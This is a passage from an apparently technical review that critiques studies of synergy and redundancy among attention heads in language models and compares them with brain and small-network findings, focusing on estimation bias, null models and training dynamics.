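Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used nearly the same method in *Spontaneous Functional Differentiation in Large Language Models*, which first appeared in March and which they revised substantially in May. Their main model was Qwen3-8B-Base, a version of Qwen 3 not trained to follow instructions. They recorded it answering ten grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They measured activity in the same way, and also used MMI and assumed normal distributions.

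One difference is that they subtracted a head's average redundancy from its average synergy without first converting the values to ranks. In the four-head example, this gives −0.30 bits for head A, −0.09 for B, −0.11 for C and −0.13 for D, so head A drops from the middle of the ranking to last place. Subtracting bits preserves the size of the differences, but it lets whichever quantity varies more dominate the result.

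In Qwen3-8B, the most synergistic heads are again in the middle layers. In the March version, Zhang and colleagues placed them in layers 11 to 23 and described a clear boundary on either side, although they also fitted a smooth inverted-U curve to the same data.

The pattern is less clear in the four other models in the revised version. The most synergistic region lies in the early-to-middle layers of Qwen3-4B and is broader in Qwen3-14B. In Llama 3.1 8B, synergistic and redundant heads alternate across the intermediate layers, and the pattern in Gemma 3 12B is broad and noisy. Zhang and colleagues argue that the exact location should vary with a model's depth and design, and that it matters less than the concentration of synergistic heads away from the outermost layers.

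A peak anywhere outside the outermost layers is a much easier test to pass than a peak in the middle. If "outermost" means the first and last tenth of the layers, a peak at a random depth would pass 80 percent of the time, and five models with random peaks would all pass about a third of the time. The results for Llama and Gemma also seem to conflict with the inverted U that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found in the same model families. The two studies used different prompts, different ways of scoring heads and not always the same models, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the conflict.

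#### Feed-forward blocks

Zhang and colleagues also examined the feed-forward blocks, which maps of attention heads leave out. They treated each layer as one unit and measured the length of the vector that its feed-forward block adds to the residual stream. They then repeated the analysis with the sum of the attention and feed-forward outputs.

In Qwen3-4B, the feed-forward blocks alone shifted gradually from redundancy towards synergy with depth, and a more concentrated region appeared in the intermediate layers only in the combined measure. In Llama 3.1 8B, the feed-forward profile had strong local variation, and adding attention also made the intermediate region clearer. Gemma 3 12B was irregular with or without attention.

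Zhang and colleagues conclude that attention and feed-forward blocks produce the pattern together: attention selects information, and the feed-forward blocks then transform it. A simpler explanation could also account for the profiles, in which attention activity has its own middle peak that remains when feed-forward activity is added. Under either explanation, a map of attention heads covers only part of the model.

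#### Probes for abstract rules

Zhang and colleagues also tested what the middle layers represent, using short sequences that follow a rule about repetition. The rule ABBA, for example, gives "cat dog dog cat" with one set of words and "oil pig pig oil" with another. The model saw two complete examples of a rule, then the first three words of a third.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a model's internal activity. Zhang and colleagues trained one for each layer to identify which of six rules a sequence followed, using only what that layer added to the residual stream. They trained it on sequences from one set of words and tested it on sequences from a second set, so it could not succeed by recognising particular words. They trained another probe to identify the last visible word.

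The rule was easier to read in the middle layers, but the word was not. Consistent with this, sequences that followed the same rules with different words had more similar representations in the middle layers, and representations produced during mathematics problems varied along fewer dimensions there.

The choice of rules makes this test fairly demanding. The six rules are AABA, AABB, ABAA, ABAB, ABBA and ABBB, so the first three words always fit exactly two of them. A probe that detected only the repetitions in the unfinished sequence could be right half the time, while a random guess would be right one time in six. Accuracy above 50 percent would require information from the complete examples.

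The probes support the idea that middle layers carry abstract information, but they do not connect that information to synergy. They examine everything a layer adds to the residual stream, not individual heads, and they use no synergy scores. Many properties of a language model could peak in the middle layers, and any that did would match the synergy map. A more direct test would compare high-synergy and low-synergy heads within the same layer to see whether the rule is easier to decode from the high-synergy ones.

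#### Claims that the revision dropped

The March version made much stronger claims. It described the models as having "brain-like intelligence" and compared the middle layers, which change the residual stream more, with brain regions that consume more glucose. It also reported a "physical phase transition" as tasks became harder. Its evidence for the transition was two plots, one for the easy set and one for the challenge set of ARC, a collection of school science questions. Synergistic and redundant heads were mixed in the plot for the easy questions but formed separate clusters in the plot for the hard ones.

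A phase transition is an abrupt change that occurs as some quantity varies smoothly, as when cooling water freezes. Comparing two levels of difficulty cannot show whether a change is abrupt or gradual. The May version dropped the claim of a phase transition and the claims about brains, and it states that it does not claim biological equivalence. It also moved the results on global efficiency and modularity to an appendix, because they depend on how researchers construct and display the graphs.

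### Subnetwork or gradient

The maps mostly show scores that rise and fall with depth. This is weaker than a "core", which suggests a bounded set of heads that work with each other. Neither study reports a gap in scores between core heads and the rest, so researchers have to choose the boundary. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues use the top 25 percent of heads to test how damage affects mathematics performance, and the top 50 percent to test the effect of training.

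Each head's score is an average over all its partners, including those in the early and late layers, so a high score does not mean that core heads are synergistic with each other. A middle-layer head could have a high score mainly because of its synergy with heads near the input and output. Luppi and colleagues found a somewhat similar pattern in the brain, where synergy was stronger between established networks than within them.

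The synergy network's low modularity is consistent with either a dense core and a sparse periphery or no particular structure. Comparing the average synergy among core heads with the average between core and peripheral heads would be more informative, as would comparing the network with versions in which every head keeps its total synergy but has different partners.

The present evidence fits a gradual change in attention heads' synergy with depth better than it fits a separate subnetwork. Such a gradient can still be learned and useful. But if depth explains most of a head's score, "synergistic head" means little more than "middle-layer head", and experiments on the synergistic core need to compare it with other heads at the same depth.

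### The likeness to brains

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues see the match with the brain as a sign of convergence. Brains and language models differ in what they are made of and how they learn, yet both have redundancy near the input and output and synergy in between. They suggest that this arrangement may be computationally necessary for intelligence.

Researchers find a similar brain map when they repeat the analysis. *Mapping Brain Synergy Dysfunction in Schizophrenia* found high synergy in the default mode and fronto-parietal networks of healthy participants and low synergy in the somatomotor network. In *A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition*, Luppi, Mediano and colleagues (2024) used the same measures with 454 regions and cited independent work that found a similar architecture using an entropy-based decomposition.

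Other choices of measure or target give different results. *Interaction Information Along Lifespan of the Resting Brain Dynamics* used interaction information, the net balance between redundancy and synergy, and reported a major redundant role for the default mode network. This does not strictly contradict Luppi and colleagues, because a region with more redundancy than synergy can still have a positive rank difference, but it gives the opposite impression of the same network.

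In *Distributed representations of prediction error signals across the cortical hierarchy are synergistic*, researchers recorded electrical activity from five marmosets listening to sequences of sounds that sometimes broke a pattern. They measured information about the unexpected sound rather than about the brain's own next state. This information was synergistic even in low-level auditory cortex, a sensory area where it would be redundant if the map from resting scans applied to every kind of information.

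Brains and language models therefore resemble each other under one particular measure, which can give high scores to signals that merely differ from each other. The pseudonymous blogger Neuroskeptic, in *The "Synergistic Core" of the Human Brain?*, raised a related problem with a preprint of the brain study. Two regions could appear synergistic without sending any signals if both received input from other regions that really were interacting.

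The match between brains and language models is also fairly coarse. In both, synergy peaks once between input and output, and many layered systems might show the same pattern. Signals near the input resemble each other because they come from the same source, and signals near the output resemble each other because they serve the same response, while those in between have more room to differ. This could produce the peak in both brains and language models even if neither needs synergy to be intelligent.

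The mechanisms may also differ. In a simulation that accompanied the marmoset experiment, synergy between auditory and frontal regions required strong long-distance connections in both directions. A transformer has no connections from later layers back to earlier ones, so later layers can influence earlier ones only through the token the model generates, which becomes part of its input at the next step.

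Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues offer predictions that could test the parallel. If the brain's core is learned, it should emerge during development, and they cite preliminary evidence of this in infants. They also predict that stimulating the core would make it harder for people to apply a learned rule in a new context, but not to carry out the original task. That result would be stronger evidence than two similar maps, because it would be about what the regions do.

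## Estimation error, shared causes and null models

A map of synergy can peak in the middle layers even if no two heads interact. Heads differ in how quickly their activity changes and in how closely it follows the text, and both affect the scores. Researchers can check for such causes with a null model, in which they alter the data to remove any interaction, keep as much of the rest as possible, and recalculate the scores. If the altered data give the same map, the original map is not evidence of interaction.

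### Short series and upward bias

Estimates of mutual information from limited data tend to be too high. Even unrelated variables have some correlation by chance in a finite sample, and a chance correlation raises the estimate whether it is positive or negative. For normally distributed variables, the estimated information between $p$ variables and $q$ unrelated ones averages about

$$\frac{pq}{2n\ln 2}\ \text{bits}$$

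with $n$ independent observations.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues record 100 tokens per prompt, which gives 99 transitions from one token to the next. For two heads, $p = q = 2$, so two series of pure noise have an estimated time-delayed mutual information of about 0.03 bits. Under MMI, about 0.005 bits of this appears as persistent synergy and about 0.001 bits as persistent redundancy. Averaging over 60 prompts reduces the scores' variance but doesn't remove this bias, because every prompt has it.

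Sampling error also biases synergy estimates in neuroscience. According to *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, the bias is much larger for synergy than for redundancy, and the gap widens as the number of parameters grows. With 5,000 observations of two sources and a target that are all unrelated, sampling error creates about 0.0001 bits of net synergy if each variable has two possible values. If each has eight, there are 512 combinations to estimate, and the error is about 0.05 bits. The paper's corrections removed large synergy biases from brain recordings across species and recording methods.

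For the attention heads, a bias of 0.005 bits is much smaller than the 1.474 bits of persistent synergy calculated with MMI for two unrelated series with a lag-one correlation of 0.8. The bias matters only if heads differ by a few thousandths of a bit, and the published ranks do not show how much they differ. Estimation is harder for slow series because neighbouring values are so similar. At a lag-one correlation of 0.8, chance correlations between two unrelated series vary as much as if there were about 22 transitions instead of 99.

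*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, the revised version of Zhang and colleagues' study, keeps any pair of heads with at least five time steps. Five steps give only four transitions, too few to estimate how four variables vary together, so the Gaussian formula gives no finite value. With six steps, the approximation above no longer holds, and the estimate for two series of noise averages about 2 bits. The model could write up to 2,048 tokens per problem, so this low minimum may never have affected the results.

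A simple test is to repeat the analysis with half the tokens and see whether the ranking changes. Neither study reports this test or a bias correction.

### The Gaussian assumption

Zhang and colleagues assume that head activity is normally distributed, which is also the default in the code that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used. A Gaussian estimate measures only linear relations, so it can miss synergy that depends on a nonlinear rule. It is also sensitive to extreme values. For example, two heads may have unrelated activity, except that both jump to ten standard deviations above average for the same two consecutive tokens. In a 100-token response, that one event creates about 0.08 bits of persistent redundancy.

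Zhang and colleagues standardise each series by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This does not help with extreme values, because it leaves every correlation unchanged. Riedl and Rosas recommend either copula normalisation, which replaces each value with the value of the same rank in a normal distribution, or an estimator that assumes no particular distribution. Under copula normalisation, the two-token jump would count as two fairly high values and have almost no effect. Neither language-model study reports using either method.

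### Persistence and the choice of shuffle

Under MMI, two unrelated heads score twice the self-prediction of the less predictable one, as Varley's objection implies. A suitable null model therefore has to keep each head's own pattern over time and break its relation to the other head. The available nulls differ in what they keep:

| Altered data | Keeps | Destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in random order, separately for each head | How often each value occurs | Persistence and all relations between heads |
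| Blocks of tokens in random order, separately for each head | Persistence within blocks | Relations between heads, slow trends, persistence where blocks meet |
| One head shifted in time, with the end moved to the beginning | Almost all of each head's persistence | The timing of one head relative to the other, including shared effects of position |
| Two heads recorded on different prompts | Each head's persistence and shared effects of position | Interaction and shared effects of the text |
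| A model with random weights | The architecture and the prompts | Everything the model learned, including persistence |

Shuffling the tokens is the wrong test for persistence because it removes the persistence too. Two unrelated series, each with a lag-one correlation of 0.8, have 1.474 bits of persistent synergy but a null score close to zero, so the false synergy would look highly significant.

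Riedl and Rosas call for block-shuffled nulls in analyses over time. These nulls work better only if the blocks are long. Cutting 100 tokens into blocks of ten breaks 9 of the 99 transitions. The null score for the same two series is then about 1.09 bits, so subtracting it still leaves almost 0.4 bits of false synergy. A time shift breaks only one transition and leaves about 0.05 bits.

Luppi and colleagues ran such a check in their brain study. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues do not report one for language models, and Zhang and colleagues do not mention one when describing their estimation. This is the most important missing test because persistence can create far more false synergy than the bias from short series can.

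### The text as a common cause

All the heads in a model process the same text. If two heads both produce long outputs at punctuation marks, their activity is related even if neither affects the other. Position could have a similar effect, because as a response grows, a head has more earlier tokens to spread its attention over, which can shorten its output.

Two heads that do not interact can still have persistent synergy. If position accounts for half the variation in each head and the rest is unrelated noise, the pair has about 0.21 bits of persistent redundancy and 0.05 bits of persistent synergy. If each head instead has its own unrelated pattern with a lag-one correlation of 0.5, the pair has no persistent redundancy and 0.42 bits of persistent synergy.

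A common cause can therefore move some heads towards the redundant end of the ranking, which moves others towards the synergistic end because the ranking is relative. If heads in the early and late layers follow the current token or its position more closely than heads in the middle layers do, the map could have its usual shape without any interaction.

One test pairs one head's activity in a response to one prompt with another head's activity in a response to a different prompt. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) uses a similar null model for text. It uses a language model's probabilities to measure the information that two premises carry about a claim in an argumentative essay, then repeats the calculation with premises from different essays. Across three models, premises from the same essay had 5 to 38 times as much redundancy as premises from different essays, so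 most of the redundancy came from shared subject matter.

For attention heads, the cross-prompt score would show how much synergy and redundancy come from persistence and position. The difference between the real score and the cross-prompt score would still include interaction and shared responses to the text. One way to separate these is to subtract each head's average response to each common token and position, then analyse what remains. Another is to record the second head in a separately trained model that processes the same text, so that the two heads cannot interact.

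Comparing pairs of heads in the same layer with pairs in different layers would test, without new data, whether the score reflects direct influence. Heads in the same layer cannot affect each other within a step, and one can affect the other at the next step only through the token the model generates. If same-layer pairs have as much persistent synergy as the other pairs, the score mostly reflects something else. Neither study reports any of these tests.

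### Length without direction

The length of a head's output does not capture its direction. To test whether direction matters, researchers could describe each head's output with several numbers, such as its coordinates along the ten directions in which the output varies most, and check whether the same heads still rank highest.

This makes the bias from short series worse. With ten numbers per head, $p$ and $q$ are both 20, so by the formula above, 99 transitions of pure noise give about 3 bits of time-delayed mutual information. Pooling all 60 prompts reduces this to about 0.05 bits, but only if the heads relate to each other in the same way on every prompt.

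Neither study tests an alternative to length.

### Models with random weights

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues compared trained and untrained networks to test whether the architecture alone produces the middle-layer peak. In Pythia-1B, the peak appeared gradually during training, which is good evidence that the architecture alone does not produce it, at least in this model.

But training can also change how slowly a head's activity varies. Suppose training raises the lag-one autocorrelation of the middle-layer heads from 0.2 to 0.8, while the heads remain unrelated to each other. The persistent synergy of each pair would rise from 0.06 to 1.47 bits. The peak would then develop during training even though the heads never interact.

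The generated text also changes during training, from nearly random tokens to sentences with topics and punctuation. Giving every checkpoint the same text would remove this difference. A time-shifted null at each checkpoint would show whether synergy had grown by more than persistence alone would explain.

### Pairs that carry different amounts of information

Comparing pairs that carry different total amounts of information creates a further problem. *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems* (Liardi, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) shows that noise alone can change which kind of information dominates. In one example, the target is half the sum of two correlated sources, plus noise. With a noise variance of 1, MMI gives 1.12 bits of synergy and 0.88 bits of redundancy. With a noise variance of 100, it gives 0.03 bits of synergy and 0.07 bits of redundancy. The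 system goes from mostly synergistic to mostly redundant even though the relation between the sources and the signal stays the same.

Dividing by the total information does not fix this, because synergy does not grow in proportion to the total. As the noise approaches zero, the two sources together determine the target more exactly, so their joint information grows without limit. Each source alone leaves the other's contribution unknown, so its information stays finite, and the excess is synergy. Unique information usually dominated among 10,000 random Gaussian systems with 1 nat (1.44 bits) of total information, while synergy usually dominated among those with 3 nats.

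The solution that Liardi and colleagues propose is called NuMIT, short for Null Models for Information Theory:

1. Calculate the real system's total information and its decomposition.
2. Generate a random system and adjust its noise until it has the same total information.
3. Repeat this many times to obtain a range of values for synergy, redundancy and unique information.
4. Report where the real system falls within each range.

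For time series, the method adjusts how strongly the present state depends on the previous one. Changing the noise does not work here, because it rescales the signal by the same factor.

Liardi and colleagues applied NuMIT to brain recordings from people who had taken LSD (15 people), ketamine (19) or psilocybin (14), and compared them with recordings under placebo. Before normalisation, synergy, redundancy and unique information all fell under each drug. Relative to random systems with the same total information, synergy rose and redundancy fell under all three. The direction of the change in synergy therefore depends on whether synergy is measured in absolute terms or relative to the amount expected for that total.

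The method also brought two redundancy measures, MMI and common change in surprisal (CCS), into closer agreement about each drug's effect on synergy. When synergy was divided by total information, the correlations between the two measures' results were 0.07 for LSD, 0.22 for ketamine and −0.44 for psilocybin. With NuMIT they were 0.69, 0.74 and 0.79, although only the improvement for psilocybin was statistically significant. Liardi and colleagues warn that random systems may not resemble real brains, and they leave the extension to ΦID for later work. *Synergy mediates long-range correlations in the visual cortex near criticality* already applies the approach to pairs of neurons, using simulated pairs that match each real pair's time-delayed mutual information.

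A similar null for attention heads would show whether a pair is unusually synergistic for its total information. It would not replace the time shift, because under MMI all the information in two unrelated persistent series can count as persistent synergy, and an unrelated pair would therefore probably also rank near the top of the random systems.

For comparisons between layers or models, Riedl and Rosas suggest dividing by total information or using synergy–redundancy ranks, along with matched null models. Rosas also co-wrote the NuMIT paper, which argues against dividing by total information. Ranks remove differences in scale between models, but not the effect of total information on the balance between synergy and redundancy within a model.

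### Which redundancy measure the core study used

The core study does not name the redundancy function it used for ΦID, and the only redundancy formula it prints is the one for $I_{\min}$. Riedl and Rosas say the study used MMI, which is probably right because Rosas co-wrote both papers. The symbol may have caused the confusion, since Zhang and colleagues write $I_{\min}$ for what is clearly the MMI formula. Using the core study's printed formula could give results that differ from its own.

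The false synergy would remain under either $I_{\min}$ or MMI. For two unrelated series with a lag-one correlation of 0.8, $I_{\min}$ gives 0.44 bits of redundancy about their joint next state, compared with 0.74 under MMI. Persistent synergy is then 0.89 bits instead of 1.47, but a measure of interaction should be zero.

### Second measures, other lags and known answers

Neither language-model study reports a second measure of synergy. CCS, which gives the unrelated series zero persistent synergy, could serve as one. If the middle-layer peak remained under CCS, the unrelated-series problem would be a much less likely explanation for the peak.

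Both studies also compare each token only with the next one. Testing longer lags would show whether the map depends on the lag, but it would not rule out persistence as an explanation. For the unrelated series, persistent synergy falls from 1.47 bits at a lag of one token to 0.16 bits at a lag of five, so slow signals still score higher.

Researchers can also test the whole calculation on systems with known answers. On the AND gate, a Gaussian estimator gives 0.29 bits of redundancy and 0.50 of synergy, close to the exact MMI values of 0.31 and 0.50. On XOR, it gives zero synergy instead of 1 bit. The choice of redundancy measure affects the result for the two-bit copy but not for XOR, so the copy can be used to test that choice. Unrelated series with strong persistence are a more relevant test for ΦID, and the MMI version fails it. The core study reports no tests on known systems.

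### A checklist and a ladder of evidence

In October 2026, Riedl and Rosas published a 14-item checklist for claims about synergy. It covers the claim, the modelling choices, the comparison with a null model, and the software. Under the checklist, researchers should state what their null model preserves and destroys in the data, vary the time lag, and use a second redundancy measure from a different family. They should also show that their software recovers known answers, including for the two-bit copy. The items are questions rather than requirements, and researchers may depart from them if they explain why.

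| Item | Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 60 prompts, 100 tokens each | 10 problems, up to 2,048 tokens each |
| Alternative units | Heads and experts | Heads, feed-forward blocks and whole layers |
| Time lag | One token | One token |
| Redundancy measure for ΦID | Not named | MMI |
| Second measure | None reported | None described |
| Null that keeps persistence | None reported | None described |

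The checklist appeared after both studies, so they can't be faulted for not following it. Some of the work that Riedl and Rosas cite in support of the checklist also falls short of it. The study of number-guessing agents used a null model for persistence, but its two redundancy measures were $I_{\min}$ and MMI, which give the same wrong result for the two-bit copy.

Riedl and Rosas also place the core study on their ladder of evidence:

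- **Detection** asks whether there is synergy. They cite the pairwise scores.
- **Localisation** asks where it is. They cite the middle layers, in both heads and experts.
- **Causal identification** asks whether intervening on the synergistic parts has a distinctive effect. They cite the ablation experiments.
- **Control** asks whether researchers can use synergy to change the system in a chosen way. They cite reinforcement learning on the synergistic heads.
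- **Prediction** asks whether the account anticipates new results. They cite four of their own conjectures, which are proposals for future tests.

This placement is generous. According to the same paper, pairwise synergy rankings of language model components need a null model, but the core study has none that separates interaction from persistence. The higher levels do not make up for this, because a model can depend on heads for reasons unrelated to synergy.

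## Synergy about a task and how it changes during training

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues define the synergistic core by how well pairs of heads predict their own next activity. Most earlier research on synergy in artificial neural networks used a different target, such as the correct label for an image. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cite some of that research to support their findings, so it matters whether a result about one target also holds for another.

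### Labels and next states

A pair of units can have synergy about a task without having synergy about its own future, and vice versa. Suppose each unit outputs a new coin flip at every step, and the label is 1 if the two flips differ. The pair has one bit of synergy about the label but none about its own next state, because the next flips are unrelated to the present ones. Conversely, two unrelated, slowly changing series have high persistent synergy under MMI but may carry no information about any label.

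During training, persistent synergy can also rise while synergy about the label falls, if neurons' activity stays steady for longer and each neuron specialises in one label.

Measuring synergy about a label requires a task with a correct answer. Many prompts in the language-model study, such as the request for a poem about a journey through a desert, have no correct answer.

### Networks that read digits

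In *The Partial Information Decomposition of Generative Neural Network Models*, Tax, Mediano and Shanahan (2017) trained 100 small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Each network had 20 hidden neurons and learned the joint distribution of images and labels. At intervals during training, they sampled pairs of hidden neurons and used $I_{\min}$ to decompose the information each pair carried about the digit. To correct for sampling bias, they subtracted the average result for randomly permuted data.

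Tax and colleagues found that training had two phases. The neurons learned redundant information about the digit in a short first phase, then specialised in the second, each learning unique information. The mutual information between neurons rose quickly, peaked midway through training and then fell almost to zero. Around the same point, about half the neurons began to lose information about the digit while the other half kept gaining it, although the network's error rate continued to fall. Tax and colleagues had no firm explanation for this loss of information, but suggested that training had got stuck in local minima or that some neurons had come to rely on synergy with others.

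This study's main finding about the second phase concerns unique information, which is available from one neuron by itself. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as evidence of a shift from redundancy to synergy during training.

Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, object to analysing pairs, because pairs miss information that only larger groups carry. They decomposed the information in whole layers, which limited them to five neurons per layer. Their measure, representational complexity, is the average number of neurons that an observer needs to see at once to obtain a piece of information about the label:

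$$C = \frac{1}{I(X_1,\dots,X_n;Y)}\sum_{\alpha}\Pi_\alpha\, m_\alpha.$$

Here $\Pi_\alpha$ is the amount of information in one term of the redundancy lattice, and $m_\alpha$ is the number of neurons in that term's smallest group. The term {3}{12} has $m = 1$, because neuron 3 can provide its information without the other neurons. For two neurons, the formula reduces to 1 plus synergy's share of the total information.

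The MNIST network had seven layers, including three consecutive hidden layers of five neurons. Ehrlich and colleagues restricted each neuron to eight activity levels during both training and analysis. Without such a limit, a hidden layer almost always keeps different images distinct, so its information about the label stays constant throughout training. Over 20 runs, accuracy averaged 99.9 percent on training images and 95.1 percent on test images. Complexity fell during training and was lower in later layers. In a larger network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, complexity stayed level for about ten passes through the data and then fell close to the minimum of 1.

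The output format does not explain the fall in the hidden layers' complexity. The standard output has one neuron per digit, a code with a complexity of 1, so the hidden layers might have taken on the same format. But when the team used a binary output code with a complexity of 1.46, the hidden layers' complexity still fell below 1.46.

A fall in complexity is limited evidence about synergy, because the shared-exclusions measure used to calculate it assigns some redundancy and synergy even to sources that each hold a private bit. Two eight-level neurons whose thresholded values determine an XOR label have a complexity of 1.89. By the same formula, two eight-level neurons that each hold one private bit of the label have a complexity of about 1.45. A layer could therefore lower its complexity by changing from private bits to one neuron per digit, even if the label never depended on an XOR-like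 combination.

The high starting point may also be partly accidental. Five neurons with eight levels each have 32,768 joint states, and MNIST has 60,000 training images. Even with an untrained layer, an observer could tell many of those images apart, and so determine their labels, but only by seeing all five neurons.

Synergy on training data can fall even when a network memorises without generalising. In an experiment with random labels, which the network could only memorise, complexity peaked at around epoch 200, as training accuracy rose. It later fell on the training images but stayed much higher on the test images.

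In both digit studies, single neurons become more informative late in training. Early in training, the pairs of neurons that Tax and colleagues examined look redundant, whereas Ehrlich and colleagues found interactions among larger groups within layers. They think pairwise studies miss these interactions. The two studies also used different networks and redundancy measures, so comparing them does not show why their early results differ.

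### Several tasks and dropout

Synergy can also increase with learning. Riedl and Rosas cite work by Proca and colleagues (2024), who found that networks became more synergistic as they learned several different tasks or types of input, and that tasks that required combining inputs depended on synergistic neurons.

This need not conflict with the digit results, because the later networks had more to store. Ehrlich and colleagues point out that a code needs more synergy as it approaches the capacity of its neurons. The complexity is 1 if 16 labels each have their own binary neuron, and 1.67 if four binary neurons encode the same labels. A network that learns more tasks with the same number of neurons moves towards the second case, so its synergy could rise even if no task requires it to combine inputs. Training networks of different widths on the same tasks would help to separate the effect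 of limited capacity from the effect of combining inputs.

The training method also affects synergy. Riedl and Rosas list dropout, which switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step, among the techniques that increase redundancy. Suppose it switches off each neuron 20 percent of the time. If two neurons hold copies of a bit, at least one copy is available in 96 percent of training steps, whereas a bit stored in the XOR of the two neurons requires both and is available in only 64 percent. Dropout therefore favours redundant storage, even when synergistic storage would solve the task just as well.

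### Synergy as a learning goal

If synergy itself improves learning, training a network to increase it should help. In *Partial Information Decomposition as a Unified Approach*, Wibral, Priesemann and colleagues (2015) proposed expressing a neuron's learning goal as chosen terms of a decomposition, which the neuron learns to increase. Makkeh, Graetz and colleagues (2025) developed this approach in the infomorphic networks mentioned earlier. This is another kind of synergy, because the sources are a neuron's inputs and the target is its output.

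More synergy is not always better. For example, a neuron whose two inputs are independent fair coins will compute their XOR if it learns to maximise the synergy that the inputs have about its output. That output is useless if the task is to identify the first coin, because XOR carries no information about either coin alone. Maximising the first input's unique information would solve that task, since the neuron would copy the first coin. If the task is to compute XOR, maximising synergy works and maximising unique information fails.

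The success of infomorphic networks is evidence that PID terms can guide learning, but it does not show that synergy is the best term to maximise. A direct test would vary only the weight on synergy in the learning goal, then compare accuracy on tasks that do and do not require combining inputs.

### Grokking

Grokking is a sudden improvement on unseen examples long after a network has learned its training examples. In *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024) studied grokking in networks that learn addition modulo 97, where the count returns to 0 after 96. They trained five networks for each setting. Each network had one hidden layer of 250 neurons and trained on 40 percent of the 9,409 possible pairs of numbers.

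They grouped the 250 neurons into ten clusters and calculated the O-information (the balance between redundancy and synergy) for every combination of clusters. They used the lowest value to measure synergy and the highest to measure redundancy. Neither measure uses the correct sum as a target, so both describe how the neurons relate to each other.

The sequence of changes depended on weight decay, a pressure that keeps weights small. With strong weight decay, there were three main phases:

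1. Redundancy was high and synergy low while the network learned basic patterns.
2. Synergy rose sharply and redundancy fell, before the network generalised.
3. Synergy fell and redundancy rose while accuracy on unseen sums improved.

With weak weight decay, synergy and redundancy both dropped after the second phase and then both rose again, before the network reached the third.

An early synergy peak also seemed to predict which networks would generalise. Networks trained with weight decay of 0.1 or 2 showed the peak and generalised, while those trained with 10 or 50 had lower synergy and never generalised. Clauw and colleagues say the pattern needs to be checked with more models and statistical tests, since it rests on only a few settings.

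The most synergistic subnetworks were also trained alone, with all other neurons set to zero. With strong weight decay, such a subnetwork generalised in fewer epochs than the full network, but a subnetwork of the remaining neurons performed similarly. This is therefore weak evidence that synergy caused the faster learning. Random subnetworks of the same size would be a useful further comparison.

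#### The conjecture of a shift to synergy

Riedl and Rosas conjecture that grokking is a shift from redundancy to synergy. Training adjusts each weight according to how much a small change would reduce the error. For an XOR label, responding to one coin alone is no better than guessing, so small changes to individual weights bring almost no improvement until several weights are coordinated. Redundant and unique information provide a stronger signal from the start, so they expect the network to learn them first.

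Under the proposed test, the conjecture is confirmed if the hidden layer's O-information changes from positive to negative during the jump in test accuracy, and if an $\Omega$-penalty delays that jump. The penalty would have to discourage negative O-information, since negative values indicate synergy. The conjecture is false if O-information changes smoothly with training accuracy.

Riedl and Rosas think the results of Clauw and colleagues partly support the conjecture. The early fall in redundancy and rise in synergy fit it, but when test accuracy jumps, synergy falls and redundancy rises. The published curves also cannot show the predicted change of sign, because Clauw and colleagues rescaled both measures to run from 0 to 1 and took them from different combinations of clusters. They left for later work a test that disables synergistic subnetworks during training.

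Even a change in the sign of the O-information would not be conclusive. Suppose three clusters hold the two numbers being added and their sum modulo 97. Any two of these determine the third, so the O-information over all 9,409 sums is −6.6 bits. If the network then discards the original numbers and holds three copies of the sum, the O-information is +6.6 bits. Both hidden layers contain the right answer, but the first is entirely synergistic and the second entirely redundant. The training examples are 40 percent of the sums, so on those the first value would be about −4.0 bits, whether the network had memorised every answer or learned to add. Measuring O-information only on unseen examples would avoid this problem.

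The Gaussian estimator that Clauw and colleagues used gives zero synergy if each cluster stores one of the three numbers as its level of activity, because no two of the numbers are correlated. The synergy peak they observed must therefore come from other relations among the neurons. The peak could still be a useful sign that a network is about to generalise, but it does not directly measure whether the network has learned modular addition.

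The transition may also be more gradual inside the network than the jump in accuracy suggests. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that networks make continuous progress towards the general solution before accuracy jumps. A quantity that declines smoothly from positive to negative still changes sign at a single moment, so the proposed test needs to examine the whole curve as well as the zero crossing.

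### Pythia-1B during training

In snapshots released from many points in the training of Pythia-1B, a language model, the middle-layer peak was absent at first and appeared gradually, so the architecture alone does not explain it. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues go further and suggest that the core may be a marker of learned competence or intelligence.

The curves alone do not support the stronger claim that the peak is a marker of competence. They come from one model, and the analysis does not compare the height of the peak with performance at each snapshot. The same curves could appear if the peak formed well before or well after the model's abilities, in which case it would be a poor marker of competence.

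The curves also don't show whether synergy increased. Suppose heads in every layer start with an average of 0.50 bits of persistent synergy. During training, the average falls to 0.40 bits in the middle layers and 0.20 bits elsewhere, while redundancy stays the same. The middle layers would rise in the ranking even though synergy fell throughout the model.

A useful control would be to train the same architecture on text with the words in random order. The model could still learn which words are common, but would have little grammar or reasoning to learn. If the middle-layer peak still appeared, it would be a sign of training in general rather than competence. The random-label experiment by Ehrlich and colleagues shows why this kind of control matters.

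The studies of training disagree less once their targets are taken into account:

| Study | Units | Information about | Change during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax and colleagues | Pairs of neurons | Digit | Redundant information first, then unique |
| Ehrlich and colleagues | Layers of five neurons | Image label | Fewer neurons needed on average |
| Clauw and colleagues | Clusters of neurons | No target | Synergy rises, then falls as test accuracy improves |
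| Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues | Pairs of attention heads | The pair's next state | Middle layers move up the synergy–redundancy ranking |

The Pythia result could hold even if synergy about the correct next token fell throughout training. Measuring both quantities on the same heads at the same snapshots would show whether they are related. Researchers could use the actual next token in a fixed set of texts as the target.

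### Decomposing written reasoning

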